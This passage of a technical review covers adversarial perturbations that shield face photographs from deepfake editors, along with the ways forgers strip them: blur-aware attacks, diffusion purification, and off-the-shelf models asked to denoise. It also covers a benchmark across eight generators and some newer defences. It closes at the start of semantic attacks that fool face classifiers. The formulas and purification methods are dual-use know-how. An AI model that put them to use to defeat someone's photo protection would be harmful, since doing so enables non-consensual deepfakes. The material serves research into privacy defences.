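Even the 37.2% may be too optimistic for the defender. The attack took only ten steps, and longer searches had worked much better on GANimation. Ruiz and colleagues also don't report how well the hardened StarGAN edits ordinary photographs. This matters because a model that barely changes its input would be easy to make robust. They describe their method as a first step, and recent work on hardening translation GANs appears to be scarce. (Bashkirova and colleagues tested their remedies for CycleGAN only against random noise.)

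A forger can also adapt a model without computing any perturbations, by collecting protected photographs and adding them to the training set. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Boosting Active Defense Persistence* that the model then learns the protective pattern as an ordinary feature of faces and becomes immune to it. They report that conventional protections become much less effective after such retraining.

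Zheng and colleagues try to keep protected photographs out of the training set. Forgers usually use a face detector to find and crop faces, so the perturbation combines two patterns. The first disrupts the deepfake model, and the second makes face detectors miss the face or draw a box of the wrong size. To stop the patterns from interfering with each other, they place the second only where the first is weak. This should defeat an automatic pipeline, but a forger targeting one person could presumably crop the pictures by hand.

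### Why blur works best as a surprise

In the table above, blur alone let 89.2% of PGD attacks through because the attacker knew about it. Blur can work better when she doesn't, as the earlier two-pixel model with output 3a − 2b shows. Her best attack raises a by 0.05 and lowers b by 0.05, which moves the output by 0.25. If the forger first blurs the picture by replacing both pixels with their average, the two changes cancel and the attack has no effect.

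If she knows about the blur, she can treat it as the first layer of the network and trace the gradient back through it. The blur replaces both pixels with their average m, so the output is 3m − 2m = m, and she should raise both pixels. This moves the output by 0.05, a fifth of what she could achieve without blur. Similarly, the informed attack on StarGAN still succeeded most of the time, but its average damage score was only about a seventh of the score without blur.

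In the grey-box setting, Ruiz and colleagues found that even light blur could make a perturbation useless while preserving the quality of the edit. They proposed a spread-spectrum attack, which prepares for many kinds of blur at once:

x̃ₜ = clip(x̃ₜ₋₁ + α · sign(∇L(G(fₖ(x̃ₜ₋₁)), r)))

This is the usual I-FGSM step with a blur fₖ in front of the generator. The program uses a different type or strength of blur in each step, and returns to the first after the last. (The paper's own formula blurs the generator's output instead of its input, but this is probably a slip, since the defence it describes blurs the photograph before editing.)

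In the two-pixel model, a compromise attack would raise a by 0.05 and leave b unchanged. The output then moves by 0.15 without blur and by 0.025 with it, so the attack has some effect either way.

Ruiz and colleagues compared their spread-spectrum attack with an existing method, expectation over transformation, which adds up the losses for all the blurs before each step. The two performed about equally well overall. The spread-spectrum attack did better against strong Gaussian blur, which weights nearby pixels more heavily, while the older method did better on average against box blur, which weights all pixels in a square equally. The spread-spectrum attack runs the generator once per step, while the older method runs it once for every blur at each step, so with ten blurs the spread-spectrum attack is about ten times as fast.

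Later results confirm the importance of anticipating blur. *Anti-Forgery* changes a picture's colour channels but not its lightness, which is meant to make the perturbation look natural and harder to remove. On StarGAN, the method succeeded every time without blur but only 5.8% of the time after strong Gaussian blur, while PGD fell to 0%. When the search for the perturbation included blurred copies of the picture, the success rates rose to 88.5% for Anti-Forgery and 77.9% for PGD. Preparing for blur therefore helped far more than the choice of colour channels.

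*PGD-Trap* (2024) cites the 5.8% as evidence that protections need to withstand blur better, though it doesn't mention the 88.5%. Its solution is a perturbation that blur turns into the intended attack. Any pattern is a mixture of coarse and fine waves, and blur weakens the fine ones most. If H is the fraction of a given wave that survives the blur, and A is that wave's strength in an ordinary PGD perturbation, the trap uses the strength

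T = A / H

Blur multiplies this by H and leaves A. A wave that blur cuts to a tenth would have to be ten times stronger beforehand. For waves that blur almost erases, the required strength would be enormous, so the experiments used a modified formula that limits it:

T = (A / H) · H² / (H² + 0.004)

For H = 0.1, the wave becomes about 7 times as strong instead of 10. For H = 0.01, it becomes about 2.4 times as strong instead of 100.

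The trap resisted blur much better than PGD in a test on 200 photographs with StarGAN. Under a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 0.8 pixels, PGD succeeded 16% of the time and the trap 100%. At 1.0 pixels, the rates were 0% and 85%. However, the trap changed the photograph much more visibly, with an SSIM of 0.853 to the original compared with 0.981 for PGD. A stronger version of PGD with about the same visible damage as the trap reached only 26% at 0.8 pixels and 0% at 1.0, so the extra strength alone doesn't explain the trap's advantage.

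The main weakness of these tests is that they stop at a blur strength of 1.1, the value the trap was designed for. Even at that strength, the trap's success rate had fallen to 56%. A forger could use stronger blur, as Ruiz and colleagues did with 1.5, or a different kind of processing.

### MagDR: detecting the damage and repairing the input

Purification means processing a picture to remove an adversarial perturbation before it reaches the model. Blurring is the simplest method, but it treats attacked and clean pictures alike. Chen and colleagues designed MagDR to check the model's output for signs of an attack and repair the input only if it finds them.

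MagDR has two detectors. The distortion detector uses a separate network that divides the face into regions such as hair, skin and nose. For each region i, it calculates how much the model changed the picture per pixel:

dᵢ = D(Mᵢ · x, Mᵢ · G(x, c)) / Sᵢ

Mᵢ is a mask that selects the region, Sᵢ is its number of pixels, and D measures the difference between two pictures. If the forger asked for blond hair, the hair should change most, so a nose that changes more is a sign of an attack.

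This test is less reliable when the damage covers the whole picture, because the requested region is then damaged too. The consistency detector therefore applies several kinds of image processing to the input, runs the model on each version, and measures how much the edits differ. An ordinary photograph should give similar edits each time. Adversarial perturbations are fragile, and some kinds of processing will weaken them more than others, so the edits to a perturbed image will differ widely.

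To repair the picture, MagDR tries a range of restoration methods on each facial region, keeps the ones that most reduce the combined score from the two detectors, and applies them in sequence. It then runs the repaired picture through the detectors again. The forger doesn't need to know what the correct edit would look like, because MagDR uses the detectors' score to guide the repair.

MagDR detected attacks well when the attacker was unaware of it. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms and is 1 for perfect detection, was between 0.92 and 1.00 across face editing, expression changes and face replacement. For face replacement, Chen and colleagues used a nullifying attack. On this task, the consistency detector scored 0.94 against PGD, compared with 0.87 for the distortion detector.

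Edits made from the repaired pictures were also close to the correct edits, with an average SSIM of 0.88 and a typical error of about 5 grey levels. But simpler methods scored nearly as well. Saving the photograph as a JPEG gave 0.82, and a super-resolution network, which enlarges pictures and sharpens detail, gave 0.86. Adversarial training plus blur, the method of Ruiz's group, gave 0.69.

Chen and colleagues report an adaptive evaluation of the detector but not of the repairs. When attackers took the detector into account, its score fell as they used more steps, though it stayed above those of the rival detectors. The researchers wanted the repair process to be non-differentiable, so that an attacker couldn't trace a gradient back through it. That makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out, since query attacks don't need a gradient.

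*Anti-Forgery* later tested MagDR on both PGD perturbations and its own, after checking the details of its copy of MagDR with the developers. For PGD, MagDR reduced the typical error in the edits from about 64 grey levels to 9, which confirms that it works well against the attacks it was built for. For Anti-Forgery, the error fell only from 82 levels to 33, still above the threshold of roughly 28 for a successful disruption. Anti-Forgery's perturbations were computed without taking MagDR into account, so an attack that did so might do even better.

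### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion models are a natural tool for purification because they are trained to remove noise. The best-known method, DiffPure, adds some random noise to the protected photograph and lets a diffusion model take it out again. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, calls it the canonical diffusion-based defence for images. As *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) explains, the method treats the perturbation as one more kind of noise. In symbols, the first stage produces

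xₜ = √ā · x̃ + √(1 − ā) · z

where x̃ is the protected photograph, z is random noise, and ā is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the photograph remains. In the second stage, the diffusion model works back from xₜ to a clean picture.

The noise alone probably wouldn't stop the generator from responding to the perturbation, because random changes mostly cancel while a matched pattern adds up, as in the example with 10,000 inputs. The second stage helps because the diffusion model rebuilds the picture from what it has learned about real photographs, which don't contain such patterns. Adding more noise removes more of the perturbation, but also more of the person's features.

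Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, tested several purifiers on 100 celebrity portraits. For StarGAN, they protected the portraits with Anti-Forgery or with DF-RAP, which is designed to survive social networks' compression. They also tried saving the portraits as JPEGs and then halving their width and height, which can happen to any photograph online. The table shows how similar the StarGAN edits were to edits of the unprotected portraits (SSIM), so a higher number means a better result for the forger.

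| Treatment before editing | Anti-Forgery | DF-RAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.842 | 0.513 |
| JPEG, then halving | 0.892 | 0.881 |
| DiffPure | 0.812 | 0.802 |
| GridPure | 0.861 | 0.565 |
| FreqPure | 0.841 | 0.835 |
| TIP-RSR | 0.903 | 0.876 |

DF-RAP was by far the stronger protection before any treatment, but compressing and shrinking the photograph removed most of its effect. GridPure, a diffusion method, barely helped against DF-RAP. *Fragile by Design* (2025) describes grid-wise purification as cutting a picture into overlapping squares of 256 by 256 pixels, which fit the diffusion model, and cleaning each one.

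For Anti-Forgery, DiffPure brought the edits closer to the correct ones by a measure based on squared pixel differences, but the edits scored worse on SSIM. Sun and colleagues note that DiffPure tends to leave pictures too smooth, and the lost detail lowers the SSIM score.

The group's own method, TIP-RSR, compresses and shrinks the photograph, then restores the face with GFPGAN, the GAN-based face restorer that Ohayon and colleagues had manipulated. To recover fine detail, it mixes a fifth of the protected face back in. It takes 1.3 seconds per picture on an RTX 4090 graphics card, compared with 17 seconds for DiffPure and 408 for GridPure. For DF-RAP, though, its SSIM was slightly lower than that of compression and halving alone. The extra steps mainly restore the picture's size and sharpness.

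None of these purifiers was tested against a protection recomputed to withstand it. The test is still fair for a forger, who purifies an image after its protection has been fixed. The results are much weaker evidence that a hospital could rely on the same purifiers, because an attacker could design a perturbation to survive them. The hospital would also have to consider how a purifier changes clean inputs, since a doctor may need the kind of fine detail that DiffPure smooths away, while a forger needs only a plausible face.

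### Can a protection survive purification?

The woman's best response is to include likely purifiers in the search for her perturbation, as the spread-spectrum attack does with blur, but this only helps if she guesses the purifier correctly. *Towards Robust Protective Perturbation against DeepFake Face Swapping* (2025) examined 30 ways of processing a picture, such as compression, resizing and colour adjustment. Perturbations made to resist some of these also resisted others, but some had to be included in the search explicitly.

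Two recent papers design perturbations to survive purification, and both report some success. They protect against personalisation, in which someone retrains a diffusion model on a few photographs of a person to generate new ones, so the results may not apply to translation GANs. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that its perturbations stay effective after diffusion-based purification, but its method assumes white-box access. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) trains a perturbation generator with a reward for surviving purification. The perturbations kept more of their effect with this reward than without it under every light purification tested.

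Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…*, are more pessimistic. They gave protected pictures to general-purpose image models, including FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a simple instruction such as "Denoise this image". The models removed a wide range of protections without being adapted to any of them. In four comparisons, they also worked better than tools built to remove a specific protection.

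One of the protections was UnGANable, which is meant to stop a different kind of GAN-based face edit from StarGAN's. In these edits, the forger first searches for a list of numbers from which a GAN would generate the person's face, and then alters the list. UnGANable's perturbation disrupts this search.

Pleimling and colleagues also tried to defeat their own denoiser by building it into two protection methods, so that the methods would search for perturbations that survive denoising. The denoiser still removed the new perturbations easily. This is stronger evidence for the denoiser than a test against protections not designed to resist it, though two failed attempts don't prove that no protection could survive it.

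The forger also benefits from waiting, because purifiers keep improving and the woman can't update the protection on copies that other people have already downloaded. Pleimling's group found that larger and more advanced models were better at removing protections. They suggest hiding perturbations in the coarse structure of a picture, which denoising disturbs less. The only scheme they examined that does this, a watermark called VINE, held up better against denoising, but cropping 0.7% of the picture destroyed it.

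## How well do protected photographs resist current deepfake generators?

Protections that ruin StarGAN's edits often do little against newer models, especially diffusion models. This was hard to see while each research group chose its own generators and measure of success. Baek and colleagues therefore tested seven protections the same way on eight generators, and presented the results at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

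### Seven protections and eight generators

Three of the generators edit attributes: StarGAN, StyleCLIP and DiffAE. StyleCLIP (2021) follows a text description by adjusting the internal codes of StyleGAN, a GAN that generates faces. DiffAE (2022) compresses a face into a code, changes the code and rebuilds the face with a diffusion model.

The other five models swap faces, taking the identity from a source photograph and the pose, expression and lighting from a target picture. SimSwap and BlendFace use autoencoders, pSp-mix uses a GAN, and DiffSwap and DiffFace use diffusion models. In these tests the protected photograph is the source, so the woman is trying to keep her face out of somebody else's picture.

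All images were 256 by 256 pixels. The main tests used CelebA-HQ, a high-quality version of the CelebA face dataset. Tests on two other face datasets showed similar trends.

Five of the protections need a copy of the generator: plain PGD, the blur-resistant method of Ruiz's group, DF-RAP, Anti-Forgery and the Latent Attack. DF-RAP prepares for JPEG compression in much the same way that the Ruiz method prepares for blur, using an approximation of JPEG that lets gradients through. The Latent Attack, which is based on the work of Kos and colleagues, pushes the generator's internal code for the face away from its normal value.

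SCOL and NullSwap don't need the generator. Each trains a network, r, that redraws the photograph so that it looks similar to people but a face recognition program takes it for someone else:

min over r:  λ₁ · L_recon(r(x), x) − λ₂ · L_ID(r(x), x)

L_recon measures the visible difference between the redrawn photograph and the original, L_ID the difference in identity, and the two λs set their weights. SCOL works on the internal codes of a face generator. NullSwap pushes the identity towards a "null" value that matches no one. Baek's group rebuilt NullSwap from its published description, so the original might perform differently.

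### How the benchmark measures damage

Pixel error is the mean squared difference between the generator's outputs for the protected and untreated versions of a photograph. The reported numbers are consistent with a colour scale from −1 to 1, on which the usual success threshold of 0.05 corresponds to a typical error of about 28 grey levels.

Perceptual distance (LPIPS) compares an image-recognition network's representations of the two outputs, which comes closer to human judgement. BRISQUE, a quality score, estimates how unnatural the output for the protected photograph is, using only that output.

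Measuring identity is harder because generators change faces even when nobody interferes. ArcFace, a face recognition network, turns a face into a list of numbers. The identity distance d between two faces is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their lists, so it is 0 for a perfect match and about 1 for unrelated faces. Baek and colleagues introduced a calibrated identity ratio, CIDR, that takes the generator's own changes into account:

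CIDR = 1 − d(x, G(x)) / d(x, G(x̃))

Here x is the original photograph and x̃ the protected one. Suppose a generator's normal edit lies at a distance of 0.2 from the original face, and its edit of the protected photograph at 0.5. The ratio is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. If a less precise generator's normal edit lies at 0.4 and its edit of the protected photograph also at 0.5, the ratio is only 0.2, because most of that distance is present without protection. If the protection brings the edit closer to the original, the benchmark records a ratio of 0.

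The calibration can change how effective an attack appears. On DiffAE, the Latent Attack moved the edited face 0.51 away from the normal edit, which looks like a strong effect, but its calibrated ratio was only 0.01. Baek's group attributes the high distance mainly to artefacts in the background, while the face remained recognisable.

A high ratio doesn't guarantee that the person is unrecognisable, though. Distances of 0.05 and 0.10 would also give a ratio of 0.5, but a face at 0.10 is still a very close match.

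### From StarGAN to diffusion models

The table shows the pixel error for two protections and the calibrated identity ratio for four. Higher numbers mean more damage. Every protection except NullSwap had full access to the generator.

| Generator | Pixel error: PGD | Pixel error: Anti-Forgery | CIDR: PGD | CIDR: Anti-Forgery | CIDR: Latent Attack | CIDR: NullSwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN (GAN, edits) | 1.372 | 1.618 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
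| StyleCLIP (GAN, edits) | 5.409 | 0.805 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| DiffAE (diffusion, edits) | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| SimSwap (autoencoder, swaps) | 0.044 | 0.019 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| pSp-mix (GAN, swaps) | 0.543 | 0.250 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| BlendFace (autoencoder, swaps) | 0.059 | 0.038 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| DiffSwap (diffusion, swaps) | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
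| DiffFace (diffusion, swaps) | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Anti-Forgery shows the sharpest contrast between StarGAN and DiffAE. Its pixel error was 1.618 on StarGAN, a typical change of about 160 grey levels, and 0.0020 on DiffAE, a typical change of about 6. The error exceeded the 0.05 threshold on every StarGAN edit and on no DiffAE edit. The gap was narrower on FFHQ, another collection of faces, but the DiffAE error of 0.027 was still below the threshold.

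The success rate of the blur-resistant method from Ruiz's group fell from 100% to 2% between the same two models, as did DF-RAP's. PGD appears to be an exception, with success rates of 100% and 99%, but the kind of damage differed. After a PGD attack, a face detector found no face in 57% of StarGAN's outputs but found one in every DiffAE output.

(PGD's error of 5.4 on StyleCLIP is larger than two valid pictures can produce on this scale, where the maximum is 4. The raw outputs must have gone beyond the range of real colours.)

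The results depend on more than the type of model. SimSwap uses no diffusion, yet PGD passed the threshold on only 33% of its outputs and Anti-Forgery on 2%. A face swap changes a small part of the image, so averaging over all the pixels hides much of the damage, as it probably did for GANimation. PGD's identity ratio was higher on SimSwap (0.44) than on StarGAN.

PGD's success on DiffAE also depends on the number of denoising steps, which the forger can choose. Baek and colleagues varied this number:

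| Sampling steps | Pixel error | Perceptual distance | CIDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.120 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.038 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 0.022 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.021 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 0.019 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

The error of 0.119 in the main test nearly matches the result for 10 steps, so PGD's 99% success rate probably reflects an unusually short run. The average error is already below the threshold at 20 steps, which means a forger could avoid much of the damage by waiting twice as long for the picture.

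The benchmark's explanation is that repeated denoising gradually wears the perturbation away. This is plausible, since diffusion models can also purify protected photographs. But most of the decline happens between 10 and 20 steps, which looks less gradual than the explanation suggests. If the perturbations were computed for 10 steps and reused at higher step counts, part of the decline would be a failure to transfer.

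The pixel error also overstates how much the forger gains from extra steps. It fell by 84% between 10 and 200 steps, but the perceptual distance fell by only a third. The quality score improved from 97 to 59, still far worse than the 13 that DiffAE's outputs scored with Anti-Forgery, a protection that barely disturbed them. A picture made in 200 steps may therefore still look damaged.

### Why it helps to attack the identity

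On DiffFace, the identity ratio was 0.04 for PGD, 0.41 for SCOL and 0.56 for NullSwap, although only PGD had access to the model. This is probably because such a model takes the source identity from a list of numbers, which a face recognition network computes from the source photograph. The diffusion model uses this list at every denoising step, so if the list describes the wrong person, each step moves the picture towards the wrong face, and extra steps don't correct the mistake. A perturbation that leaves the list intact has little effect on the result.

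The Latent Attack results support this explanation. Like PGD, the attack adds a small perturbation to the pixels, but it targets the generator's encoder instead of its output image. It had the highest identity ratio of all seven protections on both DiffSwap and DiffFace. A perturbation's target therefore seems to matter more than whether it works directly on pixels.

A high identity ratio is less reassuring for attribute edits. NullSwap changes the photograph by about 8 grey levels per colour value, and StarGAN's edit of the protected photograph differs from its edit of the original by about 9. StarGAN has evidently turned the hair blond as requested and carried NullSwap's changes into the result. ArcFace matches the edited face to the woman less well, but her friends would probably still recognise her.

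SCOL shows the same pattern more strongly. It alters the photograph with a squared error of 0.062, and the outputs of the three attribute editors differ from their normal edits by 0.048 to 0.059, so the editors apparently worked normally on an altered face. Protections of this kind make more sense against face swapping, where the forger wants to take the identity from the photograph.

SCOL also obviously alters the photograph. The typical change is about 30 grey levels, compared with about 5 for PGD and 2 for Anti-Forgery when they target StarGAN. The structural similarity between SCOL's output and the original is only 0.58. Few people would post a portrait altered this much, so SCOL's results on diffusion models are of limited practical use.

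### Compression, blur and noise

Most photographs go through some processing before they reach a forger. Baek and colleagues processed the protected photographs in several ways before giving them to the generators. The table shows the pixel error on StarGAN. JPEG quality runs up to 100, and a lower number means stronger compression.

| Protection | Unprocessed | Blur | JPEG, quality 90 | JPEG, quality 70 |
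|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1.372 | 0.056 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| Anti-Forgery | 1.618 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Ruiz and colleagues, with blur | 0.300 | 0.317 | 0.080 | 0.060 |
| DF-RAP | 0.269 | 0.019 | 0.334 | 0.114 |
| SCOL | 0.059 | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.058 |

The two protections with the highest scores on unprocessed photographs lost almost all their effect after ordinary compression. Even light compression reduced the error Anti-Forgery caused by more than 99.9%. It did even worse than PGD, possibly because it changes only colour, which JPEG usually stores more coarsely than lightness.

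Protections held up best against the kinds of processing they were designed to withstand. The method of Ruiz's group withstood blur, and DF-RAP withstood compression but not blur. Before any processing, both did much less damage than PGD, which the benchmark presents as a general trade-off between robustness and strength. SCOL's effect hardly changed under blur or compression, and NullSwap's identity ratio on StarGAN stayed at 0.28 after compression, presumably because neither method relies on very fine patterns.

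Compression can still weaken protection that targets the identity. At quality 70, it reduced the Latent Attack's identity ratio on DiffFace from 0.69 to 0.09, while NullSwap's stayed at about 0.56. The Latent Attack was therefore better without compression, but NullSwap would probably work better for someone who posts a photograph on a site that compresses uploads.

The benchmark gives each protection a robustness score, which is the damage after processing divided by the damage before, capped at 1 and averaged over all the tests and measures. PGD scores 0.70 on StarGAN, which looks far better than its results in the table.

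One reason is that several of the tests barely changed the pictures. The random noise had a strength of only 0.001 or 0.003, well under one grey level if it uses the same colour scale. The weaker of the two blur settings, labelled 1, left PGD's error on StarGAN at exactly 1.3715. A real blur of that strength defeated PGD completely in the *PGD-Trap* tests, so the label may refer to a blur window one pixel wide, which would leave the picture unchanged.

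A protection can also score high on robustness because it had little effect to begin with. Anti-Forgery has a perfect score of 1.000 on DiffFace, where it barely worked even before processing. On DiffSwap, PGD's pixel error was 0.0046 with or without processing. Because blur and compression didn't change this error, it probably doesn't measure the perturbation's effect and may come from random variation in how the model generates pictures.

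In tests, scattered black and white specks raised NullSwap's pixel error on StarGAN from 0.005 to 0.053, but they can't have improved the protection. The error rose because StarGAN reacted badly to the specks, which a forger has no reason to add.

The benchmark also applies only one kind of processing at a time and leaves out resizing. This may make DF-RAP look more effective than it is, because it lost most of its effect when Sun and colleagues compressed photographs and then halved their size.

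### Generators that the protection wasn't made for

Baek and colleagues also computed perturbations on one generator and tested them on the others. Their transfer score is the error that such a perturbation causes in the target generator, divided by the error caused by a perturbation computed for that target. If the transferred perturbation causes an error of 0.1 and the one computed for the target causes 0.4, the score is 0.25.

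The average transfer scores mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, but they overstate how well the protections transfer. The average includes the BRISQUE quality score, which is usually above zero even for an undamaged picture. On BlendFace, for example, all seven protections scored between 1.7 and 2.4, so a perturbation with no effect there could still get a good transfer score on this measure. The benchmark's written conclusion is less favorable than the averages. It states that protections that are strong on their own generator usually lose much of their effect on others, a sign that they have overfitted to it.

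One remedy is to compute the perturbation on several generators at once. CMUA, a universal pattern from Huang's group, uses PGD for this, and LEAT uses the Latent Attack. Baek's group used DiffAE and SimSwap to compute both kinds of perturbation, then tested them on four other generators.

The published table gives CMUA and LEAT identical pixel errors on all four unseen generators, and identical identity ratios on three of them. Two different methods are very unlikely to agree to four decimal places, so some of the entries are probably copying errors. The table therefore can't show which method transfers better.

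The numbers are low even at face value. The pixel error is 0.056 on StarGAN, the easiest target, and at most 0.012 on StyleCLIP, pSp-mix and BlendFace. The identity ratios are 0.11 on StarGAN, 0.08 on StyleCLIP and about 0.01 to 0.02 on pSp-mix and BlendFace. NullSwap, which doesn't use any generator for its perturbation, reached 0.28 to 0.57 on the same four generators.

The methods differ in their results on the two generators used to build the perturbations. Compared with PGD made for one generator, CMUA's pixel error was 82% lower on DiffAE and 74% lower on SimSwap, while LEAT's was 2% and 7% lower. The benchmark describes the loss from combining generators as slight, which fits LEAT but not CMUA.

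### Three newer protections

None of the seven protections in the benchmark comes close to solving the problem, and researchers keep proposing new ones. AEGIS, GRASP and FaceDefense try in different ways to damage the generator's output more without making the perturbation more visible.

*Diffusion-Guided Adversarial Perturbation Injection for Generalizable Defense Against Facial Manipulations*, the 2026 paper that found glasses harder to block than hair colour, introduces AEGIS, a defence motivated by a weakness of the perturbation budget. If the most useful change to one pixel is 20 grey levels and the budget is 6, clipping removes 14 of them, while pixels that hardly matter may still change by the full 6.

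AEGIS therefore sets no fixed limit per pixel. It adds noise to the photograph, then removes it with a diffusion model in ten steps. After each step, it shifts the picture slightly in the direction that most damages the deepfake. The later denoising steps smooth these changes so that the picture resembles a natural photograph, but they can leave large changes where they are most useful. If the deepfake model is closed, AEGIS estimates the direction by querying it.

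GRASP, by Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Defense*, keeps the budget but changes how the search chooses its direction. It tries to damage the deepfake while preserving the photograph's structure and its coarse features, where people notice changes most easily. These goals can pull against each other. Let a be the direction that does the most damage and b the direction that best hides the change. If the two conflict, GRASP removes from each the part that opposes the other:

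a′ = a − (a · b / ‖b‖²) · b,  b′ = b − (a · b / ‖a‖²) · a

Suppose a = (3, 1) and b = (−1, 1). Their product a · b is −2, so they conflict. Simply adding them gives (2, 2), which makes no progress along b. The corrected directions are a′ = (2, 2) and b′ = (−0.4, 1.2), and their sum, (1.6, 3.2), makes progress towards both goals. (GRASP also gives the goals different weights and handles three of them in pairs.)

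AEGIS and GRASP come from overlapping teams, who tested both on 100 CelebA photographs with full access to the models. Success means a similarity below 0.4 between the swapped face and the woman's for SimSwap, and an error above 0.05 for the other models. "Change" is how much the woman's photograph was typically altered, in grey levels.

| Model | AEGIS: success | Change | GRASP: success | Change |
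|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 100% | 6 | 100% | 3 |
| AttGAN | 77.4% | 7 | 76.2% | 3 |
| HiSD | 94.5% | 5 | 100% | 2 |
| SimSwap | 100% | 5 | 96% | 3 |

GRASP seems to protect photographs about as well as AEGIS while changing them half as much, but their results aren't directly comparable. The older method of Ruiz's group succeeded on 70% of HiSD's edits in the AEGIS tests and 100% in the GRASP tests, even though both used photographs from the same collection. The choice of edits may explain the difference, since the AEGIS tests covered more attributes.

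There is stronger evidence that AEGIS survives processing. Across many strengths of compression, blur and shrinking, it succeeded against HiSD about 91% of the time on average, compared with 43% for the best rival. Li and colleagues tested GRASP on StarGAN with two kinds of blur and with rotation. It withstood Gaussian blur, but a five-by-five-pixel averaging blur reduced its success to 26%. All six methods in that test scored 100% after rotation, but an unprotected photograph might score just as well, because turning a picture on its side changes most of its pixels.

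AEGIS was also tested on closed models, using only queries. It succeeded on 95.5% of StarGAN's edits, 72% of SimSwap's face swaps and 100% of the faces generated by Arc2Face, a diffusion model that creates new pictures of a person from the numbers that ArcFace extracts. For Arc2Face, the average similarity to the real person fell to 0.07. This fits the earlier explanation, because Arc2Face has no other information about the person when these numbers are wrong. However, Arc2Face is only one diffusion model, and the test included no rival method.

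AEGIS also worked less well on unfamiliar models. Perturbations made for StarGAN succeeded on 30% of edits by FPGAN and 28% by AttentionGAN, two other attribute editors, while those from an older method, Venom, succeeded on 91.6% and 70%. The paper calls this a "minor exception", which seems to understate the gap, although AEGIS did better than Venom when the perturbations were made for AttentionGAN. The query-based version of AEGIS is also slow, and its changes are more visible. On AttentionGAN, the protected photographs had a structural similarity of only 0.79 to the originals.

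The third method, FaceDefense, is meant to block face swaps made with diffusion models. *Beauty and the Beast* (Huang and Li, 2026) starts from an earlier protection called MyFace, which perturbs a compressed code for the face instead of its pixels. MyFace had little effect when the perturbation was limited to a small size, and it visibly distorted an eye and the nose when that limit was tripled.

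FaceDefense also perturbs the compressed code. It searches for changes that disrupt face recognition and make the diffusion model predict the wrong noise. To hide the resulting distortions, it then uses a GAN-based editor to change attributes of the face, such as adding lipstick, opening the mouth slightly or enlarging the nose. A distorted mouth can then pass for a natural one. The method alternates between these two stages. Huang and Li report a better balance between protection and appearance than with earlier methods. But the edited face may still differ slightly from the person's own, and they might not like the change.

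FaceDefense realistically assumes that a person protecting her photographs can use them and open-source diffusion models, but doesn't know the target picture or any extra modules the forger may attach to his model. GRASP and the white-box version of AEGIS require access to the forger's actual model.

### Editors that follow written instructions

The benchmark covers public research models from 2018 to 2025. It doesn't include the commercial editors that now make manipulation easiest, which let a user upload a photograph and type what should change. StyleCLIP comes closest because it takes text prompts, but it is five years old and depends on StyleGAN. The benchmark's seven protections don't include PhotoGuard or DiffusionGuard, which Huang and Li list as defences against malicious editing with diffusion models.

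The benchmark's results give some reason to expect protections to do worse on these services, which use closed models and may resize and compress uploads. The models may also be good at removing perturbations, as GPT-4o was in tests by Pleimling and colleagues, so a forger could ask for a clean copy first and then for the edit.

This evidence is indirect, because removing a perturbation on request is different from ignoring it during an edit. Some commercial editors might be as easy to disrupt as StarGAN, but these studies don't give the woman a good reason to rely on that.

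### What protection can do in practice

Protection applied today does nothing for photographs already online. The threat model for AEGIS assumes that the forger has no clean copy, and the paper acknowledges that he could otherwise edit it instead. Someone relying on this protection would have to treat every new photograph before posting it, and persuade friends, employers and the local newspaper to do the same.

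A forger needs only one successful edit. AEGIS stopped 77% of edits on AttGAN. If a forger tries four photographs with that level of protection and the results are independent, there is about a 35% chance (0.77⁴) that all four attempts fail, so he will probably get a usable picture. He can also try another generator or compress the photograph first. Protection may still discourage someone who tries once with a simple tool.

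The law can place more of the burden on platforms. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires covered platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. This requirement applies whichever model the forger used and whether or not the original photograph was protected. But the person depicted, or someone acting for her, still has to find the picture and report it, and others may have copied it by then.

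An EU ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate imagery has applied since 2 December 2026. It acts earlier, by targeting the tools, so the person depicted doesn't have to prepare her photographs in advance. The ban is too new for anyone to know how well it works, and it will be difficult to enforce against a model run on a home computer. Both laws focus on intimate images, so someone who wants to prevent other unwanted edits, such as a face swap that puts her at a political rally, has to rely on other laws or on the imperfect protections described here.

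## Can edits of hair colour or eyewear fool a recognition system?

Attackers can use translation models as well as target them. To make a program misread a face, an attacker can edit the photograph with StarGAN or AttGAN and search for an edit that causes the error. A picture that fools a classifier through a visible but natural change, such as added glasses, is called a semantic adversarial example. People often dye their hair and wear glasses, so a human observer has little reason to suspect an attack.

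The classifier may only assign a label such as "male" or "female", or it may identify the person. These tasks depend on different facial features, so fooling a gender classifier is weak evidence that the same edit would fool an identity check.

### Searching over edits instead of pixels

A pixel attack on a 128-by-128 photograph adjusts 49,152 numbers. Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, adjusted at most six. Their attack leaves the photograph x alone and changes only a, the list of attribute strengths that the generator receives along with it:

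x̃ = G(x, a)

loss = max(0, f_correct(x̃) − f_wrong(x̃))

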